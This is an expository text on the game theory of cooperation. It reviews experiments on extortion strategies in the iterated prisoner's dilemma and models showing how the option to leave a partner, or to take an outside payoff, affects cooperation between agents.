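People facing an extortioner do not simply adjust their play towards their own best score. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma*, had 60 biology students play 60 rounds each against a computer program, without telling them what their opponent was or how long the game would last. The payoffs were the common ones, in units of ten cents. Sixteen students faced an extortioner with χ = 3, and fourteen faced a milder one with χ = 1.5. The other thirty faced "generous" programs, which also reward cooperation but never score more than their partner and bear the larger share of any shortfall from mutual cooperation.

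Students would have earned the most by cooperating in every round, whichever of the four programs they faced. They cooperated in 68% of rounds with the generous programs but in only 34% with the extortioners. The gap widened as the game went on. Cooperation with the generous programs rose from 53% in the first ten rounds to 76% in the last ten, while cooperation with the extortioners rose from 30% to 40%, an increase that could have been due to chance. In the last ten rounds, fewer than 14% of the students facing extortioners cooperated fully, and a third did not cooperate at all.

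The extortioners earned more than their partners. The χ = 3 program averaged 19.2 cents a round and its partners about 13, but it would have averaged about 37 if those partners had always cooperated. The two generous programs averaged 23.5 and 23.7 cents. Overall, the generous programs earned over 18% more than the extortionate ones.

Students who cooperated ten percentage points less with the χ = 3 extortioner earned about 1.1 cents less per round and reduced the program's earnings by about 2.9 cents. This is close to the three-to-one ratio that the theory implies, and Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski point out that people accept similar ratios in experiments where they can pay to punish someone. More than half of the participants said afterwards that a concern for equality had affected their choices.

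Some of this refusal may have been ordinary reciprocity, though. The students cooperated in 81% of rounds after the program cooperated and in 22% after it defected. A Tit-for-Tat player would end up in permanent mutual defection with the extortioner, which never restarts cooperation, but would reach full cooperation with a generous program, which does. Students could behave this way without noticing the unfairness or caring about it.

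Sixty rounds may also be too few for people to work out how a partly random program behaves. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016) paired 256 students with either the same χ = 3 extortioner or its generous counterpart. Games lasted 60 or 500 rounds, and only some students knew they were playing a program. Extortion earned more than generosity only in the long games where students knew this, averaging 2.94 a round against 2.26. In that condition, cooperation with the extortioner rose from 56% in the first hundred rounds to 76% in the last hundred. The extortioner averaged 3.13 a round over the last sixty rounds, more than constant mutual cooperation would have earned it.

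In the 500-round games, students who did not know their opponent was a program cooperated less with the extortioner as the game went on, so time alone did not make them give in. People seem to resist an unfair partner they might be able to teach, but give in to a machine they can't. If so, an artificial agent could extort people more successfully than another person could, as long as they knew it was a machine. A victim can always pull both players down to mutual defection, but can do better than the extortioner allows only by leaving. The conclusion by Wang and colleagues that people cannot avoid this kind of extortion without an outside option is therefore slightly too strong.

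Both of these experiments subjected people to extortion. *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* (D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo, 2021) tested whether people would try to extort others. It used a trust game instead of a prisoner's dilemma, with 112 students in fixed roles. Player 1 does best to cooperate if Player 2 cooperates more than a quarter of the time, while Player 2 is always tempted to defect. Only Player 2 can earn more than the mutual cooperation payoff, and extortion here means doing so by cooperating just often enough to keep Player 1 cooperating. The students met a new partner in every round, and Player 1 saw either Player 2's last move or the share of earlier rounds in which Player 2 had cooperated.

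When the whole record was visible, 34% of those playing as Player 2 got more than they would have from mutual cooperation. When the students submitted their strategies in advance for a computer to play, 59% did. When only the last move was visible, nobody managed it with either method. The theory had predicted this difference. With a full record, Player 2 can show that he cooperates three times in four, and others can hold him to it. If Player 1 sees only one move, she can't tell an occasional defection from a habit. If she forgives every defection, he may as well defect all the time, and if she punishes each one, he does best to cooperate throughout. Many students attempted extortion anyway, which only reduced cooperation.

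Most people in the role of Player 1 gave in to some degree. When they could see the full record, none of those with an identifiable strategy insisted on complete cooperation, and the most common demand was for cooperation at least half the time. About a fifth would cooperate with someone who did so only a quarter of the time, which earned them no more than mutual defection would. D'Arcangelo and colleagues note that rarely more than a tenth of people accept the worst offers in ultimatum games. Changing partners may partly explain why people gave in. A student who refused would lower her own payoff, while any improvement in Player 2's behaviour would mostly benefit whoever met him next. In a locked-in pair, the person who refuses also benefits if the partner gives way.

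In an ordinary prisoner's dilemma between equals, people seem to need an extra reason to extort. Becks and Milinski (2019), in *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, had 102 students play 49 rounds in fixed pairs. Without a bonus, they found no extortioners, and players cooperated in 55% of rounds. When a player could win €10 for earning at least 10% more than the partner, cooperation fell to 35% and some players behaved much like extortioners. Their partners often retaliated by defecting, but the extortioners did not become more cooperative. They earned less from the game than the generous players in the pairs without a bonus, and earned more only when the €10 was included. *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* (Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski, 2016) found that extortion was profitable without any such prize when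 one player had more power than the other.

Becks and Milinski also asked the students how willing they were to play with the same partner again, from 1 (very much) to 7 (not at all). Generous players got an average of 2.0 from their partners. Extortioners got an average of 5.1 when they alone could win the bonus, but their partners could not act on that opinion during the game.

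## Leaving for a new partner

Suppose now that the buyer's agent and the workshop's agent meet on a marketplace where either can end the contract after any week. As in the model of Graser and colleagues, both then get new partners at random from a pool of strangers who don't know their past. Partnerships also end by chance, with probability 1 − δ after each round, which also returns both players to the pool.

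Suppose also that they play the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, and that δ = 0.8, so a pair lasts five rounds on average if neither player leaves. Since players get a new partner when a partnership ends, a strategy's success depends on its average payoff per round across all its partners.

An agent can punish a defector by leaving, but the defector can also leave first. Losing a partner punishes the defector only if its next partner is likely to be worse.

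### Defect-and-run

In a marketplace where everyone cooperates with a new partner from the first round, each agent averages a payoff of 2. If one agent starts to defect in the first round and leave straight afterwards, a strategy known as defect-and-run, it gets 3 from each cooperative stranger it meets. Its victims may be ready to respond by defecting forever or leaving, but neither threat affects the agent because it has already left.

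This agent earns the game's highest payoff every round, so the others would gain by copying it. Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara (2008), in *Voluntarily Separable Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, use this argument to prove that no equilibrium has every player cooperating in the first round with a new partner. The result holds for any δ and whatever the players plan to do in later rounds. With the same payoffs, two players who cannot leave each other can cooperate from the first round and earn 2 each per round if δ is at least 1/3.

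If every agent defects and then leaves, however, none can gain by changing its own strategy. Each gets 0, and one that tried cooperating would get −1 and lose its partner anyway.

### The trust-building phase

Agents can make defect-and-run unprofitable by making the start of every partnership unattractive. Suppose they all defect for the first n rounds with a new partner but stay, then cooperate, and leave if their partner defects after that. Economists call the opening rounds a trust-building phase, or sometimes a hazing period. Graser and colleagues admit that "trust-building" is a little odd as a label. Trust builds because both partners stay, expecting to cooperate later.

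With one opening round, a fifth of all pairs are in their first round at any time and earn nothing. Players in the other pairs earn 2 each, so cooperators average 1.6 a round. A defect-and-run player must also get through the opening round before it can exploit a partner. It earns 0 in the first round and, if chance has not split the pair, 3 in the second. It averages 2.4 per partner over 1.8 rounds, or about 1.33 a round. It earns less than a cooperator because it changes partners more often and so spends more of its time in opening rounds.

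For n opening rounds, a fraction δⁿ of pairs are past the opening, so cooperators average δⁿ(b − c). A defect-and-run player gets b from a partner with probability δⁿ, and spends 1 + δ + ... + δⁿ rounds with each partner on average. Its average is δⁿb divided by that number of rounds. Cooperating pays at least as well when

b/(b − c) ≤ 1 + δ + ... + δⁿ.

Graser and colleagues derive an equivalent condition and show that no other deviation does better once it holds. An agent that leaves during the opening rounds never gets more than 0, and one that cooperates too early gets −1 and loses its partner.

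With b = 3 and c = 1, the left side is 1.5.

| Opening rounds (n) | Lowest δ that supports cooperation | Cooperators' average at that δ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.08 |
| rising without limit | towards 1/3 | towards 0 |

As n grows, the right side of the condition approaches 1/(1 − δ), and the required δ falls towards c/b, the threshold for a locked-in pair playing grim trigger. Free exit therefore delays cooperation without ruling it out, but the delay can eliminate nearly all the gains. At δ = 0.37, only about one pair in seven gets past the second round, whereas a locked-in pair would earn 2 per round from the start.

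Long partnerships can also need a long opening when cooperation brings little benefit. With b = 1.5 and δ = 0.8, agents need four opening rounds and average about 0.20, compared with 0.50 for a locked-in pair.

A delay between partners would also deter agents from defecting and leaving. If every agent had to sit out one round, earning nothing, before drawing a new partner, defect-and-run would average 1.5, while agents that cooperated at once would average about 1.67. Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara note that economists had already used unemployment in this way to explain why workers don't shirk and move on, and had also studied partners who begin with a little cooperation and increase it gradually. A marketplace that matches software agents instantly removes the delay, so its members may need to build cooperation gradually.

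Information about strangers could shorten the trust-building phase. *Voluntarily Separable Prisoner's Dilemma with Reference Letters* presents a later version of the model in which partners who have reached the cooperative stage can write each other letters. Nobody can verify what a letter says, but its existence is enough to shorten this phase.

The players may also shorten the phase themselves. If it is longer than necessary, some players may drift into reciprocating early cooperation. This doesn't lower their payoffs while nobody cooperates early, and it then lets players who do so spread. Graser and colleagues find that this can happen whenever a phase one round shorter would also have been an equilibrium.

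In an early simulation, described in *Preferential Partner Selection in an Evolutionary Study of Prisoner's Dilemma*, Ashlock, Smucker and colleagues let agents choose and refuse partners according to the payoffs they expected. Some populations evolved to open with a few defections and cooperate from then on, without anyone designing that opening.

Being able to start again with a stranger also protects agents from exploitation within a relationship. Suppose everyone uses one opening round, and after it a buyer's agent starts defecting at random in a fraction p of weeks. A workshop that keeps cooperating averages 2 − 3p. Starting over would give it 1.6, so it should leave once p exceeds about 13%, which limits the buyer's average to 2.13. If the workshop were locked in and its only alternative were mutual defection, it would do better to keep cooperating until p reached two thirds, and the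 buyer could average almost 2.67.

### When some players cooperate at once

The theorem rules out only populations in which everyone opens with cooperation. Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara describe mixed populations in which some players cooperate immediately and others defect for one round first. In one example, T is 60, R is 55, P is 0 and S is −1, and each player has a 95% chance of surviving from one round to the next. Almost nine in ten players in the pool cooperate immediately.

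The others get 60 when they meet one of these early cooperators, but they lose a partner who would have been worth 55 a round. The early cooperators occasionally get −1, but they usually meet each other and skip the opening round. Everyone averages about 54, compared with about 50 if they all went through that round. The risk of a bad match now discourages players from leaving a good partner, so most of them can skip the opening round.

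This works because defecting earns only slightly more than cooperating in that example. But with b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.8, players who defect in the first round earn more than those who cooperate from the start, whatever the share of each in the population, so the early cooperators would die out.

### Out-for-Tat

Out-for-Tat is a simpler rule, with no opening phase and no retaliation. It cooperates with everyone, stays with a partner who cooperates and leaves one who defects. In *Leave and let leave*, Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Vega-Redondo (2014) trace it through earlier models, where the same rule or a very similar one appears as CONCO, MOTH and Walk Away. They use the term "conditional dissociation" for the general mechanism of leaving in response to a partner's behaviour.

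The idea goes back at least to Schuessler (1989), in *Exit Threats and Cooperation under Anonymity*. He found that cooperation could emerge among selfish players even when they had no memory or reputations and nobody could trace a defector who had left. Vanberg and Congleton (1992), in *Rationality, Morality, and Exit*, tested a "moral program" that never defects but leaves when its partner defects. It did well against various rivals, including Tit-for-Tat. EdK-Group, in *Exit, Anonymity and the Chances of Egoistical Cooperation*, later extended Schuessler's result to a wider set of strategies. Uncooperative players again did badly under conditions that seemed ideal for hit-and-run exploitation.

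These results seem to conflict with the success of defect-and-run in a population of cooperators. They can be reconciled because the pool of available partners fills up with defectors. Out-for-Tat players who find each other stay together and rarely look for a new partner, while defectors are always looking.

Suppose a population contains only Out-for-Tat players and defectors who leave other defectors, again with b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.8. The two do equally well when Out-for-Tat players make up three quarters of the population but only half of the pool. A defector then gets 3 from half of its partners and 0 from the other half, an average of 1.5 a round. An Out-for-Tat player gets −1 for one round with half of its partners and 2 a round for five rounds with the other half, which also averages 1.5 a round. Defectors would do better than Out-for-Tat players if more of the population played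 Out-for-Tat, and worse if somewhat fewer did.

However, cooperation cannot get started if fewer than a quarter of the players follow Out-for-Tat, because they earn less than the defectors and disappear. Partnerships also have to last. Defectors always do better when δ is below 0.75, but a single opening round of mutual defection makes cooperation an equilibrium even with δ as low as 0.5.

Izquierdo and colleagues found a similar dependence on time in simulations with 400 players. Each player either always cooperated or always defected, and could base its decision to stay only on its partner's last move. When players lived for fewer than eight rounds on average, cooperation almost vanished. With average lifetimes above thirty rounds, the population settled into a state with a good deal of cooperation. With average lifetimes of twenty rounds, the population could end up in either state, and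 sometimes switched between them.

One run began with naive cooperators who never left a partner. Defectors who stayed with these cooperators soon took over. As the cooperators died out, the defectors had fewer players to exploit. Out-for-Tat players then spread by leaving defectors quickly and staying with each other, though some defectors survived.

Izquierdo and colleagues kept the strategies this simple to isolate the effect of leaving. The mixed population is easier to invade when players can use more complex strategies. For example, a newcomer to the half-and-half pool described above could defect in the first round with each partner, then cooperate with any partner who stayed. It would do as well as a defector against the existing players. When two such newcomers met, they would average 1.6 and so do better than everyone else.

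### Simulations with and without exit

Graser and colleagues let strategies of any complexity evolve. They represent each strategy as a finite automaton, which has a list of states. Each state specifies whether the player cooperates, defects or leaves, and the partner's move determines the next state. A strategy with one trust-building round needs only three states. It defects in the first, cooperates in the second as long as its partner does, and leaves in the third. With enough states, an automaton can approximate any strategy as closely as one likes.

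The simulations used 100 players. From time to time, a new player replaced an existing one and copied a player's strategy, and higher earners were more likely to be copied. About once in every 250 such events, a strategy mutated instead. Two sets of simulations differed only in whether automata could leave.

Graser and colleagues found at least as much cooperation with exit as without it for every combination of b and δ they tried. Averaged over all combinations, cooperation was 42% higher with exit. They warn against reading much into the exact figure, because it would have been larger if they had stopped at b = 5 instead of 6, and somewhat smaller if they had stopped at 7. The 42% is a relative increase, not a rise in percentage points, and cooperation averaged under 79% even in the most cooperative combination.

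Higher cooperation here means higher welfare, because nobody sits out and each act of cooperation in the donation game adds b − c to the total. Average payoffs therefore rise in proportion to the cooperation rate. An exit that only removed uncooperative pairs from the count could not raise welfare this way.

Part of the explanation is assortment, meaning that cooperators meet each other more often than they would by chance. Graser and colleagues compare two strategies that defect in the first round and then cooperate. One punishes a later defection by leaving, and the other by defecting for as long as the pair lasts, as in grim trigger.

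Against a single permanent defector, the grim strategy is a better deterrent than leaving. With a grim partner, the defector gets 3 once and then 0 until chance separates them, so with δ = 0.8 it averages 0.48. If its partner leaves instead, the defector can exploit somebody else and averages 1.33.

The comparison changes when defectors are common. Suppose half of the population always defects and never leaves. If the other half are grim players, they average 0.72 and the defectors 0.24. Replacing the grim players with players who punish by leaving raises these averages to 1.06 and 0.35. The leavers have a bigger lead because they spend about 74% of their rounds with each other, despite being only half of the population. They can spread through a population of permanent defectors once they make up about 5% of it, while grim players need 12.5%.

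Punishing by leaving also beats punishing by staying when the two compete directly. A player whose partner has defected can stay and get 0, or leave and risk meeting another defector. With b = 3 and δ = 0.8, leaving is better unless permanent defectors make up more than 91% of the pool. Graser and colleagues prove that, for any b and δ, defectors are already doing better than both kinds of punisher whenever staying is the better choice.

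These advantages make cooperation last longer once it has evolved. It still breaks down as it does among locked-in pairs, when mutants that never punish spread by chance and let defectors in. If mutations are extremely rare, these mutants have either died out or taken over before a defector appears, and exit makes no difference to how easily the defector succeeds. At higher mutation rates, defectors often arrive while some players still punish. Players who punish by leaving soon get away from the defectors, while those who never punish stay with them and tend to die out. The population therefore recovers more often than it does with grim trigger.

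Exit also helps a population get out of universal defection. If players can't leave their partners, the population can escape only if play continues long enough for someone to gain by cooperating first. Exit adds a second route. When everybody defects, a player who defects and then leaves does as well as anyone, so this habit can spread by chance. Once it has, staying distinguishes a player from the rest. A newcomer can then defect once, stay, and cooperate only if its partner has stayed too. It risks nothing against players who leave, and it gains when it meets another player with the same strategy.

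This route works for any δ, but the resulting cooperation will not last if δ is below c/b. In the simulations at δ = 0.9, populations escaped universal defection sooner, on average, when players could leave.

Graser and colleagues assume that players never make mistakes. An accidental defection should do less damage where partners can leave, because it ends the relationship but both players can still cooperate with new partners. Under grim trigger, it would end all of the pair's future cooperation. *Repeated prisoner's dilemma with errors and option to leave* (Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Boyd, 2025) included errors and allowed all 162 strategies that depend only on the last round. When outside events rarely broke up pairs, the option to leave made cooperation considerably higher and more robust. With moderate rates of error and experimentation, the classical strategies that never leave, such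 as Tit-for-Tat and win-stay, lose-shift, almost disappeared.

### Leaving a group

Leaving a defector in a pair hurts only the defector, but leaving a group may also hurt the members who were cooperating. Qu, Kurokawa and Han (2021), in *Social cohesion V.S. task cohesion*, model groups of five in a public goods game. Each player has one token to keep or contribute, and the group splits three times the total contributions equally. A contributor gets back 0.6 of its own token, but if everyone contributes, they all end up with 3 instead of 1. After each round, players leave if they have seen more defections than they will tolerate. A single departure dissolves the group and sends all five members back to the pool.

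This makes mistakes damaging. If each player accidentally defects 5% of the time, a pair of cooperators who tolerate no defection stays together for about ten rounds on average. A group of five with the same rule lasts between four and five rounds. In the simulations of Qu and colleagues, the most successful cooperators tolerated one defector.

When Qu and colleagues made players more willing to stay regardless of what had happened, cooperation fell, and at the extreme only about 10% of players cooperated. Cooperation rose when dissatisfied players who had been satisfied in the previous round stayed often enough. Groups of cooperators could then survive an accident, while persistent defectors still lost their partners. Qu and colleagues also describe an earlier version of the model in which members who wanted to stay could remain together after others left. That supported cooperation better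 than breaking up the whole group.

If the remaining members do carry on, the game may change. Wardil and Amaral (2018), in *Cooperation in public goods games*, study groups that shrink because players leave at random, however anyone has behaved. The game multiplies contributions by a fixed number and divides them among the remaining players. If that number is 8 and the group has ten members, a contributor gets back 0.8 of its token. After three members have left, it gets back 8/7 of its token, more than it put in. Cooperation did best when players were likely, but not certain, to stay. The game had a maximum number of rounds, and a group that nobody left would never become small enough for a contributor to get back more than it put in.

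## Leaving for a fixed payoff

Suppose now that the firms have no other partners available, but the bicycle maker can weld its own frames and the workshop can go back to repairs. Either agent may end the contract after any week, and under the common payoffs both firms then earn 2 a week from then on. Neither agent will therefore accept an average of less than 2 a week. Defect-and-run is much less attractive than in a marketplace, because a defector gets 5 once and then 2 a week, with no new stranger to exploit.

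### Declining to play

In the simplest models, such as the optional prisoner's dilemma, players decide whether to take part before they know anything about their partner. *Cooperation in the spatial prisoner's dilemma game with probabilistic abstention* (Cardinot, Griffith and colleagues, 2018) describes a version in which both players get a fixed payoff L, between P and R, if either abstains.

This option does not preserve cooperation if strangers meet for a single round. Let L be 2, and let q be the share of cooperators among those willing to play. A cooperator then averages 3q and a defector 1 + 4q. Defectors always do better, so q falls. Once q drops below 1/4, defectors average less than 2, and everyone does best to abstain. Szabó and Hauert (2002) found in *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma games with optional participation* that all players end up abstaining, whatever the initial mix,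 in a population where anyone may meet anyone.

Cooperation can recover in larger groups in a voluntary public goods game, where players can stay out for a fixed income. In the earlier five-player game, which triples contributions, a contributor gets back only 0.6 of each token it puts in if everyone takes part. If three players stay out, the other two split the tripled contributions, so each gets back 1.5 tokens for every token it puts in. Contributing is then the better choice whatever the other player does. The same happens in groups that shrink as members leave, but here the groups are small from the start.

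*Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (2008) describes the cycle that results when players can stay out for a fixed payoff. When most players contribute, defecting gives a higher payoff, but once defectors are common, staying out is better. As more players stay out, groups shrink until contributing is profitable again, and cooperators spread. This draws players back in, and as the groups grow, defecting again becomes the better choice.

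Pairs can't go through this cycle because they can't shrink to a smaller group. A public goods game for two is a prisoner's dilemma only if the multiplier is below 2, and then a contributor never gets its whole token back from its own contribution. Chen, Zhou and Wang (2022) note in *Evolutionary dynamics in repeated optional games* that larger groups have the same problem, and that everyone eventually stays out if the multiplier is below 2 and players meet only once.

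The cycle prevents permanent mutual defection, but players may earn no more in the long run than they would without the game. In the standard model, a strategy spreads when it earns more than the average and shrinks when it earns less. If the population keeps returning to the same mix, all three strategies must have the same average payoff over a full cycle. Players who stay out always get the fixed payoff, so the other two strategies must average that amount too.

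### Leaving after seeing what a partner does

In Khodarinova and Webb's model, players can react to their partners. Conditional cooperators follow Out-for-Tat, but after a break-up, both players receive a fixed payoff z in every later round instead of a new partner. The value of z affects cooperation in two opposite ways.

Once cooperation is common, a good exit makes it harder to sustain. A defector who meets a conditional cooperator gets 5 and then z in each later round, while a cooperator would get 3 throughout. Under the common payoffs, cooperating pays at least as well when

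δ ≥ 2/(5 − z).

This is the grim-trigger threshold with z in place of the mutual-defection payoff. When z is 2, δ must be at least 2/3, and when z is 2.5, it must be at least 0.8. Fujiwara-Greve and Yasuda (2009), in *Cooperation in Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Outside Options*, also find that cooperation requires more patience when players can leave for a fixed payoff above the mutual-defection payoff. An uncertain exit payoff with the same average may require less patience than the fixed one.

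When defection is common, however, a high exit payoff helps cooperation get started. A conditional cooperator who meets a defector gets 0 in the first round, then leaves and gets z in every later round. Two defectors who stay together get 1 in every round. The cooperator therefore does better than they do if δz is greater than 1. If it couldn't leave, it would never make up the first-round loss.

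| δ | Exit payoff above which cooperators can invade defectors | Highest exit payoff at which cooperation is stable |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.11 | 2.78 |
| 0.75 | 1.33 | 2.33 |
| 0.6 | 1.67 | 1.67 |

Below δ = 0.6, no exit payoff meets both conditions. This is also the δ at which cooperation becomes risk dominant for a locked-in pair. The thresholds match because the exit payoff z cancels out when a player compares cooperating with defecting. A player who thinks its partner is equally likely to cooperate or defect expects to end up with z half the time whichever it does, since it will leave if it cooperates and its partner defects, and its partner will leave if the reverse happens.

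If z is a little too high for full cooperation to be stable, the population can still settle into a mixture of conditional cooperators and defectors. With z = 2.5 and δ = 0.75, Khodarinova and Webb's formula gives 87.5% conditional cooperators and 12.5% defectors. After the first round, about 77% of players are in cooperative pairs, 22% live alone and fewer than 2% are stuck in mutual defection. Everyone averages about 2.86 a round, more than the 2.5 they would get by living alone from the start.

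More recent theory also suggests that an outside option can help where defectors are common. *Cooperation When Surrounded by Exploiters* (Moav, Pascali and Pauzner, 2025) models randomly matched agents who cannot tell whether a partner is patient or an impatient exploiter. When there are many exploiters, even patient agents fail to cooperate, but an outside option makes cooperation possible even if only a tiny fraction of agents are patient.

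### Sitting out and coming back

An agent might also leave temporarily and then return to the same partner. Chen and colleagues model this with a repeated public goods game in which players can opt out of any round and rejoin later. They kept the multiplier below 2, so even in the smallest group, players got back less from their own contribution than they put in. In simulations with groups of three, about 94% of moves were cooperative, far more than when players had to take part in every round or met only once.

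Being able to opt out let players punish defection for longer. Suppose three players use a multiplier of 1.4. Each gains 0.4 a round if all contribute, while a lone defector gets 0.93, which is 0.53 more. If one round of mutual defection follows, the defector loses only 0.4, which isn't enough to deter it. But everyone can instead opt out for one round and defect for another before cooperating again. The defector then loses 0.8 minus the payoff for opting out, which deters it as long as that payoff is no more than about 0.27.

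Players in this model remember only the last round. Without the option to leave, they would struggle to punish for two rounds and then stop, because after a round of mutual defection they couldn't tell whether it was the first or the second. With the option, the two rounds look different. Strategies that punish in this way made up less than 1% of those available, but the population used them more than 96% of the time. Cooperation fell to 71.5% when Chen and colleagues removed these strategies, and to about 40% when they also removed the closest variants.

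A small payoff for opting out was enough to sustain cooperation, and a large one reduced it because players preferred the safe income. Chen and colleagues also added a chance that an attempt to opt out would fail, in which case the player repeated its previous move. Cooperation stayed high until about nine in ten attempts failed. An agent might therefore benefit from being able to request a pause in a contract, even if its requests usually go unanswered.

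### Exit on a network

The results change again when players deal only with their neighbours and copy the successful ones. On a square grid, Szabó and Hauert found that the cycle could continue even in two-player games. Defectors spread into areas of cooperators, abstainers into areas of defectors, and cooperators into areas of abstainers. The average payoff was higher than an abstainer's income but far below the payoff from full cooperation. Cardinot and colleagues found still more cooperation on a grid when players abstained only some of the time. Occasional abstention protected cooperators from defectors before the cooperators had formed clusters.

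*Exit rights open complex pathways to cooperation* (Shen, Jusup and colleagues, 2020) is motivated by China's rural communes. The economist Justin Yifu Lin argued in 1990 that forbidding farmers to leave the communes had removed a deterrent to free riding and so contributed to the famine of 1958 to 1962. Other economists dispute this. In the model, two cooperators get 1 each, a defector who meets a cooperator gets b, and everyone else who plays gets 0. A player who exits gets a fixed payoff, and its partner gets 0.

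If any agent can meet any other and pairs play only once, everyone exits whenever the exit payoff is positive, however small. If pairs play long enough for Tit-for-Tat to work, any positive exit payoff prevents universal defection, because exiting yields more than defecting against a defector. Cooperators then take over if their initial share of the population is larger than the exit payoff. With a payoff of 0.2, they must start as more than a fifth of the population, so a smaller positive payoff makes it easier for cooperation to spread.

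On a grid, the outcome depends much more delicately on the exit payoff. With b = 1.4, the simulations gave four results:

| Exit payoff | Outcome on the grid |
|---|---|
| 0 or less | Defectors take over |
| Above 0, up to about 0.49 | All three types coexist in a cycle |
| About 0.49 to 0.52 | Cooperators take over |
| Above about 0.52 | Everyone exits |

On networks with random links, the cycle could swing so widely that the players who exited died out by chance. Defectors then took over at exit payoffs between about 0.30 and 0.35, even though exiting had a higher payoff than mutual defection. On networks where a few players had very many links, those players mostly cooperated and the others switched between defecting and exiting. Shen and colleagues conclude that exit rights are "certainly not a panacea". They also point to the experiment in *Decision making in the prisoner's dilemma game*,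 where an exit option reduced defection but left fewer people cooperating overall.

### When both partners get the same exit payoff

Wilson and Wu tested a fixed exit payoff on students at the University of Pittsburgh. Two partners ran a joint project, and in each round each of them decided whether to put in effort at a cost of $1. The project earned $5 if it succeeded and $2 if it failed, and the partners split the money. It succeeded 98% of the time if both put in effort, 50% if one did and 10% if neither did. Partners saw whether the project had succeeded but not what the other had chosen. On average, this is a prisoner's dilemma:

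| Average payoff per round | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | $1.47 | $0.75 |
| Defect | $1.75 | $1.15 |

With δ = 4/5, a partnership earned money for five rounds on average. If either partner left, the project ended for good, and both received the same fixed amount in each remaining round. Wilson and Wu varied this amount from $0.75 to $1.35.

| Exit payoff | Cooperation in round 1 | Cooperation while still together | Rounds 2–5 spent together |
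|---|---|---|---|
| No exit | 49% | 42% | 100% |
| $0.75 | 63% | 58% | 97% |
| $0.85 | 63% | 55% | 98% |
| $0.95 | 83% | 74% | 94% |
| $1.05 | 63% | 58% | 75% |
| $1.15 | 51% | 53% | 79% |
| $1.25 | 60% | 59% | 76% |
| $1.35 | 53% | 52% | 74% |

People cooperated more when they could leave, but the size of the exit payoff made no significant difference to cooperation among pairs who were still together. The high figures at $0.95 come from a single session of 16 students and may reflect an unusually cooperative group.

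In their first choice, before they could have learned from using an exit, about 70% of students who had one cooperated, compared with 57% of those who didn't. Wilson and Wu suggest that the option to leave may have prompted people to think ahead. The gap narrowed with experience. By the last ten games, 63% of students with an exit paying less than $1 opened by cooperating, as did 54% of those with a higher-paying one. The rate for students without an exit ended just above 50%.

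A better exit did not reduce cooperation in Wilson and Wu's game, although in theory it softens the punishment for defecting. It also softens the loss for a cooperator who meets a defector. As in Khodarinova and Webb's model, the two effects roughly cancel out for someone who has little idea what the partner will do. This may partly explain the result, although the noise in the game makes the calculation less exact.

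Efficiency, which Wilson and Wu scored as 0% for permanent mutual defection and 100% for permanent mutual cooperation, followed a different pattern. In the last ten games, it averaged 47% for exit payoffs below $1. It dropped to about 24% at $1.05, then rose by about 10 percentage points for every extra ten cents.

The low-paying exits did well because people cooperated more when they were available and almost nobody took them. The drop came when people began to leave. Mutual defection pays $1.15 on average, but nine times out of ten it pays $1.00. A cautious person might prefer an exit worth $1.05 because it beats the usual result of staying and defecting. But it pays less than mutual defection does on average, and it rules out any return to cooperation. A round spent apart at $1.05 scores −31% on the efficiency scale.

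When the payoff for leaving rose above $1.05, people kept leaving at about the same rate, but each separation reduced efficiency by less. A round apart has an efficiency of 31% at $1.25 and 62.5% at $1.35. At $1.35, leaving is so attractive that the only equilibrium outcome is for the partnership to end immediately. Many students tried to cooperate anyway and reached an efficiency of 54.6%, less than they would have got by leaving at once.

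Efficiency was significantly higher with an exit than without one at four of the seven payoffs, and significantly lower only at $1.05. Part of the benefit may come from players being more patient after a failed project, which did not prove that their partner had defected. Wilson and Wu estimated that about 10% of strategies would overlook a first failure when there was no exit, compared with about 36% when there was an exit that paid less than $1.

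Other experiments found that people were better off when leaving was difficult. *Better stuck together or free to go* (Gaudeul, Crosetto and Riener, 2017) also studied joint projects with uncertain results. Welfare was higher when barriers to exit were high. With low barriers, people left too often, partly because they overestimated the chance that their partner would leave. In *Flexibility in Long-Term Relationships*, an experiment with an inventory game, pairs who had to stay together earned more on average than pairs who could separate and find new partners.

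### When the exit payoffs are unequal

A contract can also give the partners different amounts when it ends. Wilson and Wu tried three such rules, each with 27 to 29 students. The results below are from the last ten games and include an equal exit payoff of $1.25 for comparison.

| Payoffs after a break-up | Cooperation in round 1 | Cooperation over rounds 1–5 | Rounds 2–5 spent together |
|---|---|---|---|
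| $1.25 each | 57% | 42% | 70% |
| $1.25 for the one who leaves, $0.75 for the other | 9% | 2% | 1% |
| $1.25 for the one who leaves, $1.35 for the other | 48% | 37% | 76% |
| $1.25 for the more cooperative partner, $0.75 for the other | 89% | 83% | 94% |

When the partner who left got more, 89% of students left at the first opportunity. If both left in the same round, a coin toss decided who got the larger amount, so they averaged $1.00 each. They could have earned $1.15 each by defecting in every round, or $1.47 by cooperating. But anyone who expected the other to leave was better off leaving too, since waiting would bring only $0.75. Students learned this fear over time, as 24% had cooperated in the first round across all games. Wilson and Wu compare the rule to a failing law firm, where the first partners to leave may take the clients and the last may be left with the debts.

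Paying more to the partner who was left made each student want the other to leave. Cooperation was somewhat lower than with equal payoffs, but not significantly. The way students punished each other changed more. After cooperating and seeing the project fail, 9% left and 49% defected, compared with 27% and 25% under equal exit payoffs above $1. Students who started defecting were also less likely to return to cooperation. Severance pay can have this effect, since an employee who wants to leave may behave badly in the hope of being dismissed.

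The third rule imitated an arbitrator. A program counted how often each partner had cooperated and gave the larger amount to the one who had cooperated more. Leaving therefore punished a defector severely but was tolerable for the partner who left. Cooperation rose with experience only under this rule, and efficiency reached 77%, the highest in the study. Students rarely had to use the punishment. They also forgave readily, and about two thirds of those who cooperated and then saw a failure cooperated again.

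The arbitrator's rule and the rule that favoured the partner who left both paid a separated pair $2.00 a round in total. At the start of a game, almost all players cooperated under the arbitrator's rule, and almost all left under the other. How the money is divided can therefore matter more than whether players can leave or how much a separated pair receives.

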